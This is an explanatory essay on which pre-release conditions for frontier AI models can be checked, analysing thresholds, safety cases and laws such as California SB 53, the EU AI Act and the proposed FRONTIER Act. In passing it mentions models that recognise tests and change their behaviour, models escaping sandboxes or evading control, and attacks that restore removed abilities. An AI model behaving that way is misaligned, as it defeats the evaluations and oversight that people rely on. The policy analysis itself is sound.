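# Release conditions that can be verified before an AI model ships

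## What a release condition is and what makes one checkable

A release condition is something that must be true of an AI model, or that someone must show to be true, before its developer may release it. Release means making the model available to people outside the developer. Such conditions appear in developers' own safety policies, in a growing number of laws and in proposals for licensing, and they differ greatly in how far anyone can check them. A clerk can confirm in a minute that a developer has filed a test report, but nobody can determine in advance whether the model will ever help someone cause a catastrophe, and even years of use would settle that only in part.

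Release conditions apply mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Their generality makes the conditions hard to write. A tester can check a brake against its purpose, but a frontier model drafts contracts, repairs software and answers questions about virology, and its developer cannot list everything users will do with it.

### From training to release

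A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting a very large body of text and other data. In further training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Throughout this process, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Staff may test one checkpoint, use another for their own work and release a third, later one, so a release condition that refers to "the model" is ambiguous unless it identifies the checkpoint.

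Testing takes place during training and increases towards the end. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of virology questions, a simulated company network for the model to break into, or a few thousand requests the model should refuse. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. A safeguard is anything the developer adds to keep a capable model from doing harm. Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights, such as refusing dangerous requests. Others operate outside the model, such as a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones.

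OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes one large developer's sequence of safeguards. During research, the company confines a model to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). While staff use the model internally, the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. Once outsiders have access, the company guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

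Only that last step is release, so a release condition comes late. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A release condition does nothing about a model that escapes its sandbox during development. For this reason, *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models much as the US certifies aircraft, would require developers to get a permit from the regulator before they start training.

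A developer can release a model in several ways. It may give access to a few trusted partners, whom it can name and hold to a contract. It may run a hosted service that anyone can send requests to. The weights then stay on computers the developer controls, so it can add a classifier, change the model or switch it off. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. People who hold open weights can retrain the model and run it without any of the surrounding safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A model that meets a condition as a hosted service may therefore fail the same condition as a download. Parties other than the original developer can also release a model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counts anyone who makes a model available for general use as a provider, including hubs such as Hugging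 Face that distribute other people's weights.

### Three kinds of condition

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule bars release or requires extra safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards for Astra but did not bar its release.

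A demonstrated property is a statement about the model's behavior that the developer or someone else must show is true. An example is "The model gives usable help in response to fewer than one in a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack."

A technical mechanism is a component or control that must be in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists several for unreleased weights: encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls that include approval by more than one person.

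In practice developers combine these conditions. A test result above the capability threshold obliges the developer to install a mechanism, and the developer then reports a failure rate as evidence that the mechanism works. But none of these conditions measures risk, which in established safety engineering means the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier developers instead use capability as a proxy for risk, which captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside factors such as who the attackers are. The proxy is attractive because a tester can measure a model's abilities in a laboratory, but not its attackers.

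### Five questions to put to a condition

Someone who has to draft a release condition, or judge whether a model has met it, can put five questions to it:

1. Does it have a pass mark?
2. Can anyone observe the answer on the model before release?
3. Can someone other than the developer repeat the check?
4. Does the result carry over to real use, including hostile use?
5. Does the result survive later changes to the model?

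A pass mark is the result, fixed in advance, that separates meeting a condition from failing it. As Ziosi and colleagues recount, US aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. By contrast, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its policy on severe risks, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group recommends what is sufficient, and the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation. (OpenAI is rewriting this policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.) OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a pass mark. It sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have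 reached a threshold, but the final decision also rests on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

There are good reasons to allow that judgment. Tests are noisy, developers may be tempted to train towards a single number, and a careful assessor may notice warning signs that the score doesn't reflect. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, which a rigid number might not have required. But with judgment involved, outsiders cannot tell from the scores whether the model met the condition.

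*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a condition at the opposite extreme. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with an auditor, and could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and later as many as 90. The proposal mainly concerns use inside the company, though annawang notes that the same wait could block release. Anyone can check the condition by counting the days, but the proposal doesn't specify what the testers must find in that time.

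Whether anyone can check a release condition before release depends on where the harm arises. Pre-release evidence includes evaluation results, inspections of safeguards and records of internal use, all gathered while only the developer and its chosen testers have the model. Post-release evidence comes from public use and includes usage data, incident reports, successful attacks and slow effects on institutions. Raman and colleagues sort harms by whether they arise at the level of the model, the system or society, and use speech recognition as an example. Testing the model alone can show that it makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Whether those mistakes enter court records and affect judgments depends on how courts use the transcripts. Researchers could learn whether unequal outcomes then widen across a population only by following that population over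 time. Similarly, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address influence operations and other harmful manipulation better than evaluations before release.

Repeating a check requires access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could verify rules on large-scale AI, attributes much of the difficulty to identifying which models, code and data a developer actually used, so that an inspector can test them. At present, developers mostly grant access voluntarily. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies, and noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month. In November, OpenAI moved toward giving outsiders access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessors from Apollo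 Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examining its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure on-site environment and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This access is substantial, but OpenAI set up the arrangement itself. If a condition depends on an outside check, its drafter has to give the outsider a right of access, or a developer can leave the condition unmet by declining.

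Even a repeatable test result may not hold in real use, because testers try only a sample of inputs and the public will try many others, some with ill intent. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models already in production at seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. They add that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, regularly fails to find weaknesses before release. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a large expert review, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. A drafter can respond with a safety margin, setting the pass mark some distance below the level thought dangerous, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. It is harder to decide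 how wide the margin should be, because testers seldom know how much of a model's ability they failed to bring out. For this reason, OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound.

Models change after they are tested. Developers update them, customers connect them to new tools, and outsiders retrain them when the weights are public. A passing result can be fragile, as it is with machine unlearning, a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Ziosi and colleagues report that existing methods suppress harmful abilities in most situations, but that hostile users can easily restore them with prompting or a little further training. A hash of the weights helps with part of this problem, because any change to the weights changes the hash and shows that the test result is out of date. But the hash stays the same when someone adds a tool or weakens a classifier,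 because neither changes the weights.

### A vague condition, rewritten three ways

A rule that allows release only if "the model poses no unreasonable risk" sets no threshold and does not specify what to compare the model with. Ziosi and colleagues describe how frontier developers often judge the risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's. The same model could be reasonable on one baseline and unreasonable on another. If every developer measures against its rivals' latest release, total risk can rise year after year while each model passes.

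No one can observe the risk by examining the model alone, because it depends partly on who will use the model and what defences they will meet. Two honest assessors could disagree about the same evidence, so a second check would not expose an error in the first. The wording's great merit is that it refers to real use, but a developer's laboratory evidence would still have to hold there. The word "poses" also doesn't specify which version of the model the condition covers or the date at which it applies.

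Here are three replacements that a drafter concerned with cyberattacks might try. The numbers are invented.

The model meets the threshold if, after 200 hours of expert elicitation with a stated set of tools, it produces a working exploit for no more than one of 50 unpublished flaws in hardened test systems. If it produces working exploits for more than one, release requires further safeguards.

The property is that the model gives usable help with none of 3,000 requests for help with an attack, which testers draw at random from a sealed collection. Testers use 3,000 requests because a model that failed on one in every 1,000 would pass only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Passing therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 1,000.

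The mechanism: a safeguard classifier screens every request and answer, and the developer can cut off all access to the model within an hour.

| Wording | Pass mark | Observable before release | Repeatable by others | Carries over to real use | Survives later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unreasonable risk | None | In part | No | Refers to real use, but the evidence may not carry over | Unstated |
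| Threshold | One exploit in 50 | Yes | Yes, with the same model, tools and test systems | Weakly, since attackers may spend more than 200 hours | No; new tools or training can raise ability |
| Property | No failures in 3,000 | Yes | Yes, with fresh requests | Only to requests like those in the collection | No; retraining can undo it |
| Mechanism | Every request screened; one hour | Yes, on the service as built | Yes, with access to the service | Its presence does; its effect needs a separate test | Only while the developer keeps it running |

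Each replacement leaves something out. The threshold covers ability in only one field, so a model well below it can still do harm, for example by writing convincing fraud at scale. The property is tested on randomly drawn requests, but an attacker tries variations until something works, and a program can send thousands of them in an afternoon. A model that failed once in every 5,000 requests would pass the test more often than not (0.9998³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55) and could still give that attacker what they wanted. Confirming that the mechanism is in place doesn't measure how dangerous the model is or how much the classifier misses. This condition is also meaningless for a model with open weights, because whoever downloads it can leave the classifier out.

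All three together still cover less than the original sentence. They leave out manipulation, discrimination, and whatever nobody has thought of yet. "No unreasonable risk" covers all of that, but applying it requires a judgment on the total risk, which safety engineers call risk aggregation. Ziosi and colleagues find risk aggregation underdeveloped for frontier AI, where it is unclear, for instance, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. There is a decent argument for keeping the broad sentence in a law as a general duty that a court can apply after something has gone wrong, but it gives an official nothing to check before release.

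### Filed, run, passed, safe

A rule-maker can require an official to confirm that the developer filed a document, that somebody ran a test, that the model passed the test, or that the model is safe. Official language often shifts between these four levels.

A filing condition is the easiest to check and the easiest to mistake for a stronger one. One developer wrote in its published safety policy that it should release systems only if its safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave this one 10% for proof that the safeguards suffice, because the developer acknowledged the need for proof but supplied none, and 0% for outside verification, which the policy never mentions. The policy would still meet a condition that required only publication.

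To confirm that somebody ran a test, an official needs records of which checkpoint was tested, on what date, with which tools and with how much elicitation. To confirm a pass, the official also needs the results and a pass mark that the developer could not adjust after seeing them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines California's frontier AI law, under which developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have powers to verify the claims. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, officials would receive filings they could not verify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international AI institutions, would have governments strengthen verification in stages. Companies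 would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would run the tests, and eventually a regulator would decide whether to authorise release and could order more tests, more safeguards or more training.

A product can pass every test it is given and still be unsafe, and more of the same testing does not reveal the danger. *Certified Safe* opens with the American case of Elixir Sulfanilamide. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill company dissolved a common drug for strep throat in a liquid, and its control laboratory cleared the product after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody at the company had tested for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison used as antifreeze. The company shipped 633 crates, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator write a list of specific requirements for each model and that the developer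 propose an experiment for each requirement, but it counts a complete list and reliable experiments among the major unsolved challenges.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer sets out the claim, the reasons for it and the test results or inspections behind each reason, so that a reviewer can challenge a particular step. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful, because engineers developed safety cases for mature technical systems and no such argument can rule out a hazard that its writers failed to imagine, so a polished one may create false confidence.

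A law requiring developers to prove their models safe would stop every release if officials applied it literally, because nobody can currently supply such a proof. If they applied it loosely, they would have to accept weaker evidence, and nobody would have decided in advance what should be enough. That evidence might be a long document, or a perfect score on a narrow test that has little to do with the danger.

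## What laws and bills require before a model is released

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly required documents rather than proof that a model is safe. As of 5 December 2026, none of the main laws in force there required a developer to meet a test threshold set by the government before releasing a general-purpose model. Each developer chooses its own tests and limits, and publishes or files a description of them by the day of release. Stronger conditions appear mainly in bills that have not passed, and in two state bills that governors either vetoed or had rewritten. China does set numerical tests, largely of what a model will say.

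In the table, a filing is a document that must exist, a test is an evaluation that somebody must run, whatever the result, and discretion means an official or a court decides case by case.

| Instrument | Status on 5 December 2026 | What must exist or happen before release | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | Technical documentation; for the most capable models, also evaluation, risk reduction and security | Filing, test, mechanism |
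| EU Code of Practice, model report | In use; developers choose whether to sign | A report justifying release against the developer's own criteria | Filing, with a self-set threshold |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework and transparency report | Filing |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Filing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit not tied to any release | Filing |
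| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days; classified cyber benchmark | Test |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | Company disclosure statement and transparency report | Filing, with discretion in emergencies |
| Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill | Proposed | Participation in a federal testing programme | Test |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Draft | Reasonable care | Discretion, usually a court's |
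| Anthropic's leaked bill | Draft, under revision | No government approval; a court could block a model | Discretion |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm; ability to shut the model down | Property, mechanism |

### Two bans that became disclosure duties

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, whose release condition was much stronger than the one now in force. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a very large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. Before training began, the developer would also have needed to be able to shut the model down completely.

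Under an earlier draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a developer would have had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities with a margin for safety. This would have been hard to do honestly, because the developer would have had no model to test and would have had to extrapolate from earlier, smaller ones. A California State Assembly analysis of a later version lists amendments that removed a "limited duty exemption" and required third-party audits from 2028. The analysis calls the result a strong framework but warns that some provisions still needed refinement before anyone could implement them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless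 of whether they were used in risky settings.

A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

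New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with text that closely follows California's law, in many places word for word. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

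The complaint was fair, because a ban on unreasonable risk gives an official nothing to check before release. The legislature could have made the ban specific, for instance by listing tests and limits, but it dropped the ban instead. The replacement is easy to check, but its only restriction on what a developer may release is that the developer must follow its own published rules.

### What California requires on release day

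SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It imposes heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, review it at least once a year and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 lets the developer choose the level of each threshold and the safeguards, and it sets no minimum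 role for outside assessors.

The second document is specific to each model. "Before, or concurrently with" releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report. For every frontier developer, the report gives:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and kinds of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

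A large developer also includes in its report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report.

An official could check most of this in an afternoon by comparing the report with the list and its date with the release date. But the developer may publish the report at the moment of release, so nobody outside the company has to read it before the public gets the model. The duty to report also doesn't depend on what the assessments found. A report would be complete even if it truthfully disclosed that the model had crossed the company's own danger threshold, that the safeguards had performed poorly and that no outsider had been involved.

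SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so whether that release was lawful would depend on the framework. If a framework rules out release above a given threshold unless a named safeguard is working, the state can enforce that limit even though it didn't write it. A vague framework gives the state almost nothing to enforce, because an official would struggle to show that a release had breached a clause like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized".

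The developer can also change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Under that clause alone, a company could loosen a limit, release a model that the old limit would have blocked, and publish the change and its justification afterward. Drafters could close this gap by making each change take effect only after publication, or by applying the framework that was public when testing began.

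SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claims to have run a test it never ran breaks the law, but an official would need to see the test records to find out. The developer must keep any information it redacts from the published documents for five years.

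The law also limits which risks the reports must address. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that helped thousands of people commit small frauds would cause no single incident of that size, so its developer could leave fraud out of the assessment.

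### What New York and Illinois add

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is law but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate's official page of the state code (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers will also have to file disclosures with the state from then on.

New York's framework must describe "in detail" how a large developer "handles" each topic, while California's need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. The difference is small, but it gives an official better grounds to reject a page of generalities. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. New York's more important addition may be an office within the Department of Financial Services that will implement the act. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make and enforce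 rules as broad, so if New York wants frameworks to follow a common format, it may be able to require one without new legislation.

The third law is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a transparency report with essentially the same contents as California's, which a system card can again satisfy. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the act is the first state law to require developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

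The audit follows a fixed schedule, so a developer could release a model in February and learn only in December that it had departed from its framework. The auditor also checks only compliance with the framework, so a developer that sets a weak threshold and keeps to it would pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027 for the law's disclosure and whistleblower provisions, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit.

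The same briefing argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. But for most of 2026, only California's law has been in effect.

### The European model report

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Providers must document how they trained and tested each model and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, though some open-source models are exempt. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Open-weight models above the EU threshold are not exempt.

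Providers of these models must evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model adequately. The Act requires the testing itself, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to describe and follow its own approach to assessment. The Act doesn't specify a result that a model must achieve.

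The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, gives more detail. A signatory commits to setting criteria in advance for which systemic risks it will accept, with a safety margin, and to going ahead only if the model meets them. It must also write a model report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The AI Office should normally receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the code allows some delay if the signatory sends an interim version.

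This is closer to a safety case than anything in the American state laws, because the developer has to connect its evidence to the decision to release. But the developer still writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them, and it can release the model without the office's agreement. The office can later demand information, evaluate the model itself and, if the risk is serious, have the Commission restrict or recall it, but a recall can't retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

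### Voluntary tests and secret criteria

Unlike the state laws, the US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a government test of the model itself. It allows the government up to 30 days of access and uses a classified benchmark to measure the model's cyber abilities. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer can release a model without taking part. The order also exempts open weights, the only form of release that cannot be reversed. In Britain, too, testing has depended on developers' consent, which guarantees little. Reports in September said that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep new models from the AI Security Institute.

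Officials can apply a classified benchmark before release, and it may well have a precise pass mark, so it does better on those points than most published frameworks. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria cannot prepare for them or dispute them. Other researchers cannot repeat the test, and the public cannot find out whether officials held two companies to the same standard or moved the pass mark after seeing a result. If the test became compulsory, a company could lose months of revenue over a score it could not contest.

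There are still good reasons to keep tests secret. Public test questions tend to end up in training data, which makes a high score weak evidence of ability. A detailed cyber benchmark might also describe weaknesses in real systems, which would help attackers.

A government could meet most of this objection, though, by publishing the rules of the test and sealing only the tasks, since the case for secrecy is mostly about the tasks. The published rules would cover the pass mark, the number of tasks, the tools allowed, the hours of elicitation and the route of appeal. The government could also publish a hash of the sealed tasks before testing starts, so that a cleared reviewer could later confirm that nobody had swapped them. Outsiders still could not judge whether the tasks were any good, so cleared experts from outside the testing agency would have to do that.

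### A bill that weighs benefits against catastrophe

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 with a bipartisan group of cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would place new duties on three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A very large one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

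Much of the bill follows California's law. Large developers would have to publish a framework, and every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or at release. The bill would go further by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so developers could no longer decide alone what a framework contains. Large developers would also need a yearly compliance audit. Publishing a model's weights could count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new report even if the model was already available as a hosted service.

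Only one of its provisions would be an outright bar, prohibiting a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact, but nothing about the model. An official could verify all of it before release but could not use it to judge whether release was wise.

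The bill's substantive standard is in its definitions. "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. One natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. If B is the expected benefit, and each possible catastrophe *i* has probability pᵢ and cost cᵢ, the model meets the standard when

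B > p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model should bring $40 billion of benefits in a year but might contribute to a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If the chance of that is one in 500, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes, but at one in 200 the loss is $50 billion and it fails. No evaluation in use today could distinguish between those two probabilities, so an assessor could reach either answer in good faith.

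The comparison is also lopsided because it counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. Smaller harms are left out, even if they are widespread. The bill also sets no ceiling on risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass with a chance of disaster that most people would find intolerable. However, a limit that ignored benefits might block a model that prevents more deaths than it risks, and regulators in other fields are used to weighing benefits against risks.

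The *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes this standard as the benchmark for assessments by independent verification organisations, which the government would license. Each very large developer would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards met the standard. The bill doesn't make the standard a condition of each release, so a company could release several models between reports.

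If the verifier found a weakness, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The verifier would also have to issue a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities had made an earlier favourable finding out of date, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to retain a verifier, refuse it access or don't respond to its reports, but no fine for an unfavourable finding itself. The verifier may be under more pressure than the developer, because it can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short.

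The government would need an emergency order to stop a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a verifier that reached the same conclusion would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. According to Trahan's summary, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and at a hearing the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The decision would be at the Secretary's discretion, but the government would bear the burden of proof, so the developer would never have to show that a model is safe enough to release.

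The section granting this power partly addresses secret criteria. If the Secretary has published assessment methods relevant to the finding, the department must apply them and attach the results to its written statement, but the section does not require the Secretary to publish any methods.

Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, it would take time to put verifiers in place. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first licence to retain a verifier. Meanwhile, the bill would override the overlapping parts of state laws, among which the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States might no longer be able to set stricter release conditions for catastrophic risk.

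The FRONTIER Act does not look close to passing. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session on the bill and, after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, wanted to add language on containing models during development. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Any bills not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

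### Other proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter condition in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless its developer took part. Developers would have to provide material on request, which could include code, training data and weights, and the fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day. An official could easily check whether a developer had complied, but a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test. The bill doesn't set pass marks. The department would later use what it learns to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

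A Senate draft would instead put a duty of care on developers. Such a duty generally requires a company to take the precautions a reasonable company would take, and courts usually decide whether it did after somebody has suffered harm. The prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful before release, but a general duty is little help to an official who has to decide whether a model can ship. In September, LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill.

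AI companies have also drafted rules. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, both from June 2026, are policy proposals without legal force. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (October 2026), in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. If a model's weights were about to become public, they could be released before a court ruled under Anthropic's draft. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not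 precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

### What a filing is worth

Legislatures have chosen to require filings partly because officials can check them without first working out how to measure what a model will do once the public can use it. However, a developer with a dangerous model can meet a filing requirement as easily as one with a safe model.

The filings are also hard to compare. If one company spends 20 hours trying to get a model to design a pathogen and another spends 2,000, both can report that they found no catastrophic risk and meet SB 53's reporting duty without stating the hours, even though the first company's result is much weaker evidence. California's legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law leaves the format to each developer. It encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but doesn't require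 them.

The best defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which a government that regulates early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They say SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, and they call it a first step that others should follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

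The statutes require some reviews that could inform later changes to the law. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify which models and developers the law covers. New York's office must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the act.

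I find no reason in any of this to doubt the defence where the science is missing.

That argument is weaker where the missing information is easy to supply. A developer already knows which checkpoint it tested, with which tools, for how many hours and against what pass mark, so disclosing those facts wouldn't require better measurement. New York's regulator may be able to demand them under its rulemaking power, and the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could do so nationally. Without those facts, a later legislature could have several years of reports and still lack the evidence it needs to set a threshold.

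## How vehicles and aircraft are approved before sale

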